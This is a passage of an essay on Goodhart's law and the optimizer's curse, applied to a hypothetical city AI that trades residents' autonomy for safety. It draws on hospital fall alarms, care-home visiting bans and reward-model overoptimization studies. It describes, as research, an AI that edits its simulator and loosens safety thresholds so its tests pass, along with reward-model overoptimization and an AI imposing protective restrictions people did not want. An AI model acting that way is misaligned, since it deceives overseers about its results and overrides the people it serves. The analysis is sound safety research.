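The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the AI overestimates the winning plan's value by an average of 3.24 × 1.005 = 3.26. Each good contributes to this overestimate in proportion to the variance of its error, so errors about autonomy account for 1/1.01, or 99%, of it.

| Plans compared | Overestimate of protection | Overestimate of autonomy | Total |
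|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 4.84 | 4.89 |

The AI's forecast of deaths will turn out to be almost exactly right, while the residents will have much less autonomy than it predicted.

The result disappoints the city but leaves it no worse off, because all 1,000 plans are equally good and it would have done no better by choosing at random. An error that is the same for every plan also does no damage, because it doesn't change their ranking. When some options really are better than others, the expected disappointment is smaller, as Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

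### When disappointment becomes harm

Suppose next that the plans' true worth and the AI's errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then has an average estimated worth of 4.58, half of which is real. The residents get 2.29, while the best plan would have given them 3.24. If the AI compares a million plans instead, they get 3.44. Searching more plans therefore leaves the residents better off, even though their disappointment also grows. This is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, which is fairly harmless.

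The search does harm when the bad plans also have the most uncertain estimates. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates are off by about $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates are off by about $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90% of the time.

New protective regimes could be like those bad actions. The AI can estimate the effect of a slightly lower speed limit from hundreds of similar cases, but it has no such cases for a ban on going anywhere alone, because no city has ever imposed one on its residents. Suppose that nine tenths of the plans are familiar ones with a true worth of +1, and the rest are new regimes with a true worth of −1. The AI's errors about the effect on autonomy have a standard deviation of 0.3 for the familiar plans and 2 for the new regimes. Its errors about protection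 have a standard deviation of 0.1 for both.

| Plans compared | Chance that the AI picks a new regime | Average true worth of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 58% | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | −1.0 |

The AI has the right weights, and its estimates are unbiased for each plan. It usually chooses well among ten plans, but among 1,000 it almost always chooses a regime that leaves people worse off, because it will nearly always have badly underestimated the loss of autonomy under at least one of the 100 such regimes. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to trust uncertain estimates less, which would help if the AI could identify them.

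But an unfamiliar plan can also be lenient, such as abolishing every speed limit. If the AI chose that plan because it overestimated how much freedom people would gain, it would underprotect them. So the optimizer's curse predicts that residents will have less autonomy than the AI expects, but it predicts overprotection only if most of the unfamiliar plans on the list are strict. That assumption is reasonable in this city, since the AI's powers are to restrict driving, climbing, diet and solitary travel, so most of the new things it can do are restrictions.

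### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's name for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law is Goodhart's Curse. It covers mistakes in the definition of the goal as well as mistakes in estimating it. To separate the two, Arbital uses three letters:

- V is what people truly value.
- T is the formal target that the designers gave the AI, hoping that it means V.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

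As the AI learns more about the world, U gets closer to T and the optimizer's curse weakens, but learning doesn't reduce the difference between T and V. Suppose the city defines autonomy as a resident's score on a questionnaire. At first the AI predicts the scores badly, so it chooses plans that disappoint everyone and score lower than it predicted. Once it can predict every score perfectly, it will find the plan with the largest combined score, even if that plan achieves its score by making people forget what they used to want.

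Yudkowsky argues that an AI's early ignorance can protect people. In his example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI has little information about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about its target and is careful. Then it scans a brain and concludes that, under the given definition, people should have heroin. After that, their shouts of "stop!" give it no new evidence. An AI that is cautious because it is unsure what autonomy means might likewise lose its caution once it becomes sure of a wrong definition.

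### Why the errors don't help people half the time

Armstrong has asked why mistakes in an objective should hurt people more often than they help. He points out that Goodhart's law contains two claims. Maximizing a proxy gives you less of the goal than maximizing the goal itself would, which is true by definition. The other claim is that maximizing the proxy eventually makes the goal *worse*, and this isn't true of every proxy. For any proxy U that eventually damages a goal V, Armstrong defines a second goal:

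V′ = 2U − V

In ordinary situations U and V are about equal, so V′ is about equal to both. If an extreme plan raises U from 10 to 20 and lowers V from 10 to 5, V′ rises from 10 to 35. People who cared about V′ would be delighted with the AI. Armstrong calls this outcome a reverse Goodhart problem. Experience of ordinary situations can't show whether people care about V or V′.

The AI's estimation errors don't cancel out, because it selects plans based on those estimates. It underestimates some plans as badly as it overestimates others, but it doesn't carry out the plans it underestimates.

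For errors of definition, we have to use what we know about people's values to judge whether a proxy overstates or understates how well things are going. Armstrong gives natural cases in which it understates this. For example, a government might maximize the welfare of its worst-off citizens when the real goal is everyone's total welfare. In general, a proxy with stronger diminishing returns than the goal will understate how well things are going.

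Autonomy is probably a case where optimizing an imperfect definition goes badly. Freedoms depend on each other, so a plan that ruins a freedom missing from the definition can make the others worthless. For example, the right to climb is worthless to someone who has lost the only bus to the crag. Arbital describes a similar asymmetry between happiness and smiles. If an AI made people truly happy, they would smile more than usual, but an AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which aren't happy. Likewise, residents who were really free would do well on a questionnaire about freedom, but the residents with the best possible scores might just have learned what to answer. Yudkowsky offers the asymmetry only as a hint about when Goodhart's Curse applies, and says that nobody has yet stated the exact conditions convincingly.

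### Rare, enormous errors

Several researchers have since worked out part of the answer, which depends largely on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare in a normal distribution, where fewer than 1% of errors above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For instance, if the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5.

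Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model an estimate as U = V + X, where V is a plan's true worth and X is an error independent of it. They then ask how good the plans are whose estimates exceed a threshold, as the threshold rises:

- If the error has a tail lighter than an exponential, and true worth has no upper limit, the average true worth of these plans grows without limit.
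- If the error is heavy-tailed and true worth has a sufficiently lighter tail, their average true worth falls back to the average of all plans. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart, because the AI might as well have chosen at random.

When errors are normally distributed, a plan with an extremely high estimate is most likely quite good with a quite large error, but when errors are heavy-tailed, it is most likely an ordinary plan with one enormous error.

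Two hypothetical AIs choose between plans whose true worth has a standard deviation of 1. The first AI's errors are normally distributed, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second estimates 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly, but credits the remaining one with a huge benefit to autonomy that doesn't exist. These false benefits vary so much in size that the second AI always chooses the plan with the largest one.

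| Plans compared | True worth of the choice with normal errors | True worth of the choice with rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A city that tested both AIs on a hundred plans would buy the second one. But with 10,000 plans to choose from, that AI would do no better than picking one at random.

Thomas and Kwa also show that if the errors are independent of true worth, the chosen rules are on average no worse than rules picked at random. That still allows a bad outcome, because rules picked at random from everything a powerful AI could impose would probably be far worse than the city's current rules.

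El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look at the correlation between the measure and the goal among only the plans with the highest measured values. If it drops to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, they call this a weak Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, so that further optimization does harm, they call it strong. Their results again depend on the error:

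- When the goal can only be between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal rises at first and then stays level.
- When the goal has the same limits but the errors follow a power law, such as the 1/x³ above, it rises and then falls sharply, back to where it would have been without any optimization.
- When the goal and the errors are both normal, the correlation fades extremely slowly, so the law is very weak.
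- When both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail wins. If this is the goal, the measure remains excellent.

They derive a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be when errors can be large. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the city shouldn't narrow the plans beyond the top half. It would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely and about 0.9999995 to select the best of 1,000 plans, both of which are hard to imagine for a measure of autonomy.

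### Errors that depend on the plan

Most of these results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to how good the plan is. Thomas and Kwa don't believe this assumption, because more ambitious plans tend to have bigger effects and are harder to evaluate. The example with the new regimes also violated it. All its errors were normally distributed, so they had light tails, but the AI still chose plans that were worse than average.

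*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a purer case. Suppose plans' true worth has a standard deviation of 1. The AI estimates every plan exactly except middling ones, worth between −1 and 1, for which its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero, yet almost all the extremely high estimates belong to middling plans, because excellent plans are much rarer than middling plans that the AI greatly overestimates. As the threshold for a high estimate rises, the average true worth of the plans above it approaches zero.

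El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail when the goal is lower. Optimizing the measure then makes the goal infinitely bad.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases in detail. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which says how they vary together. Among plans with a measured value above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is about

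m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. The goal therefore keeps rising with the threshold, even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero. They call this benign. Their result doesn't apply to the new regimes, whose errors aren't jointly normal with true worth. In a joint normal distribution, the average error can depend on how good the plan is, but the spread of the errors can't.

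In their other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse plans. The goal then falls towards its lowest possible value as the AI optimizes the measure, which is a strong Goodhart's law. It falls faster if the tail is lighter, because when large errors are rarer overall, the few that occur are even more likely to belong to terrible plans. These are two carefully chosen cases, though, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open what happens when the goal itself is heavy-tailed.

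There is some evidence from real AI systems that dependence matters. Kwa and colleagues had two reward models score 30,000 random strings of text. They also tested one of the models on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and searched for strings that it would score unusually highly. The scores looked mostly normal, and the search didn't find any enormous ones. This suggests, without proving, that the errors are light-tailed too. But other researchers had already found that optimizing small reward models too hard reduces true quality, which shouldn't happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

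### What errors about autonomy are probably like

The reward models in those tests scored pieces of text, so the tests don't show what errors about autonomy look like. Those errors might have light tails. If the AI averages over a million residents and misjudges each of them independently, the errors mostly cancel and the total error is close to normally distributed. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay suggested using many independent evaluations for this reason, but added that real evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. An AI that underestimates how much people hate being followed will make that mistake about all million residents, and averaging won't remove it.

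Using a limited scale doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the AI scores autonomy from 0 to 100. A plan that scores 90 might still be a catastrophe, in which case the error is as large as the catastrophe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that if the measure has no long tail but the goal does, the largest overestimates occur where the goal's value is lowest. The tail of the error then depends on how bad the AI's worst feasible plans are, and those get worse as its power grows.

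Feedback is another reason to expect large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content to a user, whose preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The program's designers know the user's original preference but underestimate how easily it drifts. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest measured score, about 61,100, has a true score of 986, while the best version has a true score of about 56,500. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence, but it closely resembles the case of the climbers who stop wanting to climb after the crag closes. If the AI underestimates how easily restrictions change what people want, it may rate a regime highly because the residents seem to like it.

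Interactions between freedoms could also produce a heavy tail. If having a good life of one's own depends on twenty conditions that multiply together, small proportional errors in each can combine into a very large one. The combined error roughly follows a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang couldn't analyze this case mathematically. Their numerical calculations suggest that the goal might rise, fall and then rise again, but they caution that these may be unreliable.

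Errors about small, familiar rules are probably light-tailed, since the AI can compare such rules with past cases and none of them can do much damage. Errors about a new regime for the whole city are more likely to be heavy-tailed, and to be largest for the worst regimes. Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously* and argue that a strong Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that the error can grow in any direction the measure leaves unconstrained. The second argument is better than the first, because not knowing the tail doesn't make it heavy, although it does mean the city can't rely on its being light.

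### Fixed objectives and limited AIs

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about the information in a fixed objective assumes that the designers write the objective before the AI learns what it can do. The AI then learns all about its environment and does whatever the objective ranks highest. In their electricity grid example, the designers reward the AI for having few power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because the grid shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so its software still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but there are too many others to list.

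This is also why they estimate that a safe objective needs so much information. In a simplified version of the proof, the designers sort all outcomes into, say, a million groups, without knowing which one group will be achievable. The objective has to rank a good outcome first in every group, so it needs about a million times as much information as identifying one good outcome would.

An objective that is nearly right about human welfare would violate several assumptions of the theorem:

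- The theorem treats the values of different outcomes, or clusters of outcomes, as independent, which they aren't in a formula like the city's.
- It assumes that what the AI can achieve is unrelated to what is good. In a real city, people have spent centuries making good outcomes easier to achieve, for instance by building hospitals.
- The enormous figure requires every outcome to be unlikely to be achievable. But the city's AI can nearly always leave things roughly as they are. If the designers can describe that cluster of outcomes, the multiplier falls from a million to about one.
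- The objective judges only outcomes. An objective that respects autonomy might also judge what the AI does, for example by ruling out covert persuasion whatever its results.

A nearly correct objective could still be fixed in advance, so it needn't violate that assumption. The theorem gives strong reason to worry about objectives that contain almost no information about what people want, but much less reason to worry about one that is right about most things.

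Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can provide, there is an objective that uses only that information and makes the AI useful, as long as the designers limit how hard the AI optimizes it. "Useful" means better than the best an AI could do knowing nothing about its environment or people's values. The limit is a penalty for moving too far from that ignorant starting point. The result requires only that some of the policies that look equally good at the start turn out better than others in practice, so that there is room to improve.

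The law shows that a suitable objective and a suitable limit exist, but not how to find them. A penalty of this kind can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if an AI's estimates are heavy-tailed, it can get an arbitrarily high expected score while the penalty for departing from its usual behaviour stays very small. For example, it could act like the present city council in all but one decision in a million, and in that one impose a regime whose value it overestimates by ten million points. This would add about 10 points to its average score. The penalty would be tiny because the AI almost never does this, even though residents would presumably notice the new regime.

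Limiting the number of plans is a cruder method. The AI with rare blunders was most useful when it compared about a hundred plans. But to choose that limit, the city would need to know how often the AI blundered, and it would usually see no blunders in a hundred plans.

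## Evidence from hospitals and other institutions that count harms

Hospitals have worked for years under roughly the conditions that the argument describes. When a patient falls, a nurse files an incident report and the fall is added to the hospital's total, but nobody files a report when a patient who could have walked to the bathroom stays in bed. Wards with frail patients who want to get up are therefore a good place to look for evidence that counting harms but not lost autonomy leads to overprotection.

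### How a fall became an expensive event

Between 700,000 and a million patients fall in US hospitals each year, according to *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* (Balaguera, Wise, Ng and colleagues, 2017), and 30% to 50% of falls cause an injury. In 2008 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, stopped paying hospitals for the extra care needed after a fall, which costs about $3,500 to $14,000 per patient. *Alarm with care*, a plan for a trial that would reduce the use of fall alarms in US hospitals, adds that hospitals are also under pressure because Medicare penalizes those that do badly on fall injuries and many health systems track their falls through shared reporting systems. Nobody paid hospitals for the walks their patients took, so their situation was close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, with a strong incentive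 on the easily measured task of preventing falls.

Many hospitals turned to mobilisation alarms, which usually have a pressure pad on the bed or chair that sets off a noise or a nurse's pager when the patient gets up. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, reviewed 58 studies of these alarms in hospitals and aged care. In one sample of 57 US hospitals, 36% of patients had an alarm, and who got one depended on the unit's custom rather than the patient's risk of falling. Some hospitals had a rule of "guilty unless proven innocent", under which every patient had an alarm until staff judged them safe to walk alone.

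It is hard to say how much of this the 2008 rule caused. Stephen and colleagues found no US hospital studies of alarms from the decade before the rule and 13 from the decade after, but that reflects researchers' interest rather than how many alarms hospitals used. Hospitals in England and Australia, which US Medicare doesn't pay, use the same alarms, though they may use fewer. In an Australian pilot study, 7% of patients on acute wards had an alarm, as did 11% on wards for longer recovery. The rule doesn't seem to have made American patients safer, since *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* reports no reduction in injurious falls after it.

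### Patients who wait for permission

For *Risk factors for manifestations of frailty in hospitalized older adults* (2021), Wray, Coleman and colleagues interviewed 17 recently discharged patients and one carer, and held focus groups with 22 staff, at two hospitals in the north of England. Some clinical staff feared repercussions if a patient fell. One said that if a patient had looked a little unsteady even once, staff would tell them they mustn't get up alone. Another admitted that staff were probably "better at promoting what not to do rather than what you can do".

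An 82-year-old woman recalled struggling out of bed and meeting a nurse who told her, "Get back into bed, you're not allowed to walk." She said of her stay, "It's almost like being imprisoned in a way." A 75-year-old woman, who had always done whatever she wanted at home, left hospital wondering how she would cope without the nurses. Nobody was restricting her anymore, but she had lost some of the confidence she needed to run her own life.

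Fear of falls was one cause, but staff also told Wray and colleagues that they wheeled patients to the bathroom on a commode because they were too busy to walk them there.

*Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 nurses on a Melbourne ward that prepares older patients to go home. The nurses mostly disliked the alarms. A patient could set one off by wriggling, or by "simply breathing". Patients with dementia panicked at the noise and reached over to stop it, which the nurses thought made a fall more likely. One nurse described answering an alarm while a colleague stood holding a nearly naked patient wrapped in a towel. Several said it was strange to give patients an alarm that goes off whenever they move when they are supposed to be practising moving.

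The same ward recorded 222 falls in a year. About 97% of them caused little or no physical harm, and an alarm was already in place for 62% of them. A hospital that tracks its total number of falls counts a minor fall the same as one that breaks a hip.

Surveys would probably have missed most of what the patients lost. Stephen and colleagues noticed that patients mainly rated alarms as comfortable and unrestrictive on questionnaires, but when researchers talked to patients at length, accounts of feeling offended, restricted or watched far outweighed accounts of feeling reassured. Some patients liked the alarms, and a few set them off on purpose to get a nurse faster. Patients with dementia or other cognitive impairments often get the alarms but hardly appear in this research. Only one of the 58 studies had a sample made up entirely of them.

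### The alarms barely work

All this might be justified if alarms prevented many falls, but for years nobody could tell whether they did. In 2018 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled two trials and estimated that patients with alarms had 0.93 times the risk of falling, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.24. On those figures, alarms could cut the number of patients who fall by more than half or more than double it. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021) cites this estimate and describes a later trial of a wearable motion sensor. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of patients or wards switch to the new treatment one after another, in random order, until all have it. The odds of falling were 1.54 times as high with the sensor, with an interval of 0.91 to 2.61. That looks more like harm than benefit, but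 the difference could be due to chance.

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, ran a stepped-wedge trial in reverse, in which 18 Melbourne wards that already used alarms reduced or removed them. All the wards began with their usual practice. Pairs of wards then switched in randomly chosen months, and a second random draw decided which ward in each pair would cut its alarms to below 3% of patients and which would stop using them. The trial lasted ten months and covered 157,037 patient days.

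Before the study began, the hospitals' managers and clinicians had to decide how many falls the alarms would need to prevent to justify the money, the nurses' time and side effects such as disturbed sleep. They voted for 2 falls per 1,000 patient days, which on a full 30-bed ward is about 22 of the roughly 110 falls a year. This is a break-even value, like the $100 per visit for the climbing crag.

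| Use of alarms | Falls per 1,000 patient days | Difference from usual use, adjusted for ward and month | Largest plausible increase (one-sided 95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9.94 | | |
| Reduced | 11.15 | +0.22 (−1.89 to 2.34) | 2.00 |
| Eliminated | 10.31 | +0.90 (−2.41 to 4.21) | 3.68 |

Wards that cut back on alarms just met the standard, but wards that tried to eliminate them did not, so a few patients may still benefit from having one. Staff also didn't follow the plan very closely, and the wards that tried to eliminate alarms were free of them in only 29 of 45 ward-months. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they didn't rate their sleep as better overall.

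Pu and colleagues mention mobility and autonomy among the reasons to doubt that alarms are worthwhile, but they measured neither. Their patient outcomes were falls, injuries, satisfaction, sleep, pressure sores and medication errors. The trial was designed to weigh a safety measure against its drawbacks, yet the freedom to get out of bed counted only if the people voting on the threshold thought of it.

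A much larger review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026), has since pooled 11 randomized studies. The rate of falls with alarms was 0.93 times the rate without them (interval 0.83 to 1.04), and the rate of injurious falls was the same with and without alarms (ratio 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.16). The best estimate is that alarms prevent about two falls a year on a full 30-bed ward. The optimistic end of the range is about 11, half the number the Melbourne hospitals had asked for.

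Studies without randomization had made alarms look much better. Haines and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish favourable results. In studies not registered in advance, the last few months of data also looked suspiciously good, as if hospitals had stopped counting after a lucky run. This resembles the optimizer's curse, because people who look at the results to decide when to stop tend to overestimate the benefit.

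Hospitals are an awkward example of the argument's first step. They could easily count falls, but they badly overestimated how many their alarms prevented, and they took away some of their patients' freedom for almost no benefit. The city's AI, by contrast, does save lives. An AI that had read these trials would presumably remove most of the alarms.

### When lost freedom turns up as a measurement

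Keeping patients in bed is a closer match, because it probably prevents some falls while they stay there. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* (Nicoli, Costa e Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that older patients with an acute illness spend an average of 17 hours a day lying down and 5 sitting. They take 728 steps a day, when the recommended minimum is 4,600.

Illness explains much of why hospital patients move so little. An earlier review, *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults* (Nicoli, Costa e Silva and colleagues, 2024), includes interviews with 29 American patients, nurses and doctors about what keeps patients from moving. Of those interviewed, 97% mentioned symptoms such as weakness and pain, but 79% mentioned worry about falls.

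Staying in bed does damage that a hospital can measure. According to the same review, even healthy older people lose about 12% of their aerobic capacity and 16% of the strength in the muscles that straighten the knee after ten days of bed rest. *BOOSTing patient mobility and function on a general medical unit* reports that the decline begins on the second day in hospital for patients aged 70 and over. Weak legs make falls more likely, so a patient who stays in bed to avoid falling in hospital may fall later at home.

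A hospital could therefore detect part of the loss by tracking outcomes for longer and measuring more of them. If it also measured how well patients walk when they leave, it would have a reason to let them walk, even if it cared only about their physical health. The 2024 review describes a German geriatric hospital that compared 811 patients who fell with 5,229 who didn't. More falls were associated with better results on two of three measures of mobility at discharge. Perhaps patients who practise walking both fall more and recover more, or perhaps the fitter patients were the ones who got up. In either case, a hospital that looked only at falls could mistake some of its successes for failures.

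But these measurements would capture only the physical part of the loss. A ward could make every patient walk the corridor twice a day and keep them in bed the rest of the time. Its patients might go home walking well without having had any more say over their day than before.

### Visiting bans in care homes

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the US government told nursing homes to keep out nearly all visitors, and the Netherlands and many other countries did the same. They had good reason to, because the residents were old and ill and no vaccine existed. The virus went on to kill well over 100,000 residents of American nursing homes. From May 2020, those homes had to report cases and deaths to the federal government every week, but not how many residents hadn't seen their husband or wife since March.

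The number of deaths the bans prevented is uncertain. Homes introduced masks, testing and other precautions at around the same time, and staff who went home every evening could still carry the virus in. In May 2020 the Netherlands let 26 homes readmit visitors under strict rules, and none of them reported a new infection in the first weeks. Infections were already falling across the country, so the result suggests that careful visits were safe when the virus was rare, but not that they would have been safe in March.

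The evidence that residents suffered is better. American nursing homes regularly assess every resident's health. In Connecticut, these assessments recorded more symptoms of depression in the first months of the pandemic, and the share of residents who unintentionally lost a lot of weight more than doubled. Dutch residents reported a great deal of loneliness. The bans can't account for all of this, because the pandemic also frightened residents and exhausted their caregivers. As in the hospitals, the records are best at showing physical effects, so they might show no harm to a woman who kept her weight but died that summer without seeing her children again.

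The early bans on nursing home visits may not have been overprotective, because one resident's visitor could infect everyone else in the building. The later limits were more plausibly overprotective. The last federal limits ended only in November 2021, months after most residents had been vaccinated, and many nursing home residents have little time left to live.

### When inspectors count the restriction

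US nursing homes used to tie many residents to beds and chairs, largely to stop them from falling. A 1987 federal law discouraged this. Homes had to record which residents they restrained, inspectors checked, and in 2002 the government began publishing the figures for each home. By the government's count, the share of residents in daily restraints dropped from about 21% in 1991 to about 5% in 2007.

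This is the reverse of what happened with hospital falls. Once restraints were themselves counted, institutions gave up a protective measure they had long considered necessary. Counting was not the only cause, since the law also changed what homes were allowed to do and opinion was already turning against restraints. Still, the change shows that a loss of autonomy can be recorded in its own right if it takes a form an inspector can see, such as a belt.

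Stephen and colleagues report that after the 1987 law, nursing homes adopted alarms as an apparently safer alternative to restraints. Inspectors weren't looking for alarms, and Medicare's administrators didn't classify them as a form of restraint until 2017, when they advised nursing homes to use fewer of them. People disagree about whether alarms are restraints. In one study, 30% of patients and relatives thought they were, compared with 21% of staff. In a Dutch study, only 18% of staff thought so, and they used alarms in addition to physical restraints rather than in place of them.

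### Blame as a rival explanation

Nurses may restrict patients because falls are easy to count, or because someone will blame them for a fall. These explanations are hard to tell apart on a ward, since the incident report that adds to the total also lets the manager see who was on duty.

There is plenty of evidence that fear of blame encourages the use of alarms. In the studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, nurses feared that their employer wouldn't defend them if anyone challenged a decision not to use an alarm. They expected managers and families to ask, after a fall, whether the alarm had been on. Some used alarms while doubting that they worked. A nurse in Melbourne told Considine and colleagues that families were more understanding about a fall if they knew that all the preventive equipment had been in place. An alarm can therefore be very good at protecting staff from blame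 even if it prevents no falls. Someone who only wanted to reduce falls would have much less reason to keep such an alarm, although many nurses believe that alarms work and few know the research.

Falls are as easy to count in aged care homes as in hospitals, but Stephen and colleagues found that some homes had policies that set out the case against alarms and encouraged staff to negotiate risks. Staff in those homes had less reason to fear blame if a resident fell without an alarm, and several homes removed their alarms years before hospitals tried it. In homes where residents, families and staff debated these decisions, people described falls as "less important than taking people's freedom away". Length of stay also differs. Residents live in these homes, sometimes for years, while most hospital patients leave within days or weeks, and almost anyone will accept more restriction for a week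 than for the rest of their life.

Mountaineering also supports the explanation based on blame. More than 300 people have died on Mount Everest, and their deaths are well documented, but nobody has a good measure of what climbing it is worth. Nepal still sells permits to climb it, so countable deaths don't always outweigh uncountable goods. Revenue is part of the reason, but most countries also let people climb mountains that earn the government nothing. One likely reason is that nobody is responsible for a climber in the way that a hospital is responsible for a patient. Climbers can also speak up for themselves much more effectively than patients with dementia can.

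I don't think blame is a complete alternative to measurement as an explanation, because blame depends on what people can observe. After a fall there is a date, a broken hip and an alarm that somebody forgot to switch on, but it would be very hard to sue a hospital because your mother came home less sure of herself. So blame may be one way that poor measurement of autonomy leads to its low weight. But blame works through people's fear for their jobs and reputations, and an AI can't lose a nursing licence. To the extent that blame explains what hospitals do, their behaviour is weaker evidence about the AI than about the people who build it and could be sued for what it does.

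### A ward is a weak optimizer

Hospitals also pursue their targets much less thoroughly than the AI in the argument would. Nurses in Melbourne admitted switching off alarms when they weren't supposed to, and said that patients often stood up and switched them off themselves. In some aged care homes, staff left dead batteries in their pagers or claimed the pagers were broken. Experienced nurses sometimes decided to give a patient a chance. This disobedience left patients with more freedom than the official policy did, and an AI that enforced its own rules might leave no room for it.

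On the other hand, a more thorough optimizer would have avoided some of the hospitals' mistakes. It would have noticed sooner that alarms hardly work and looked harder for ways to prevent falls without confining anyone. Wray and colleagues suggest one such measure, a programme that encourages older patients to move around in order to prevent delirium, which may also reduce falls. Like street lighting and rebuilt junctions, measures of this kind reduce harm without restricting people. Hospitals still have many of them left to try, so we can't tell from their record what a powerful optimizer would do to patients once it had used them all.

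## Evidence from current AI systems

No AI system runs a city's safety policy, but hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots for advice, and companies train those chatbots partly on measurements of what people like. Researchers can therefore test parts of the argument on real systems. They have done the most careful work on the third link, the claim that strong optimization makes errors larger.

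### Optimizing a learned reward

A developer who trains a chatbot against a reward model needs to know when higher scores stop meaning better answers. Checking with people would take a huge number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for the people:

1. They took a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as the truth.
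2. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels.
4. They optimized a chatbot against a proxy and watched what happened to the gold score.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the chatbot itself. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the optimization continued. Two formulas fit the curves well:

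best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance between the optimized chatbot's answers and the original chatbot's, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α is roughly the early benefit of optimizing, and β is how quickly that benefit runs out. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. In the second, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

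With best-of-n, this distance grows slowly as n increases. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4, and choosing among 60,000 gives only 3.2. Gao and colleagues developed their formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data made the fall less severe, but a larger chatbot made almost no difference. When Gao and colleagues replaced a chatbot of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Only the harder search did damage in this experiment, not the more capable AI, whereas the two tend to be lumped together in the argument about the city. This result may not hold for more capable chatbots, since Gao and colleagues compared just two sizes and point out that neither chatbot was capable enough to manipulate the proxy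 deliberately.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Independent, normally distributed noise could have slowed the rise in the gold score, but it could not have caused the fall.

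The rise and fall seen in the mathematical models also appears with a learned objective. But the experiment can't show that autonomy in particular would be lost, because the gold model defines what counts as good. If the gold model were trained on ratings that ignored lost autonomy, its scores would leave out that loss too, and the result would look like a success. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and real human intent as their main limitation.

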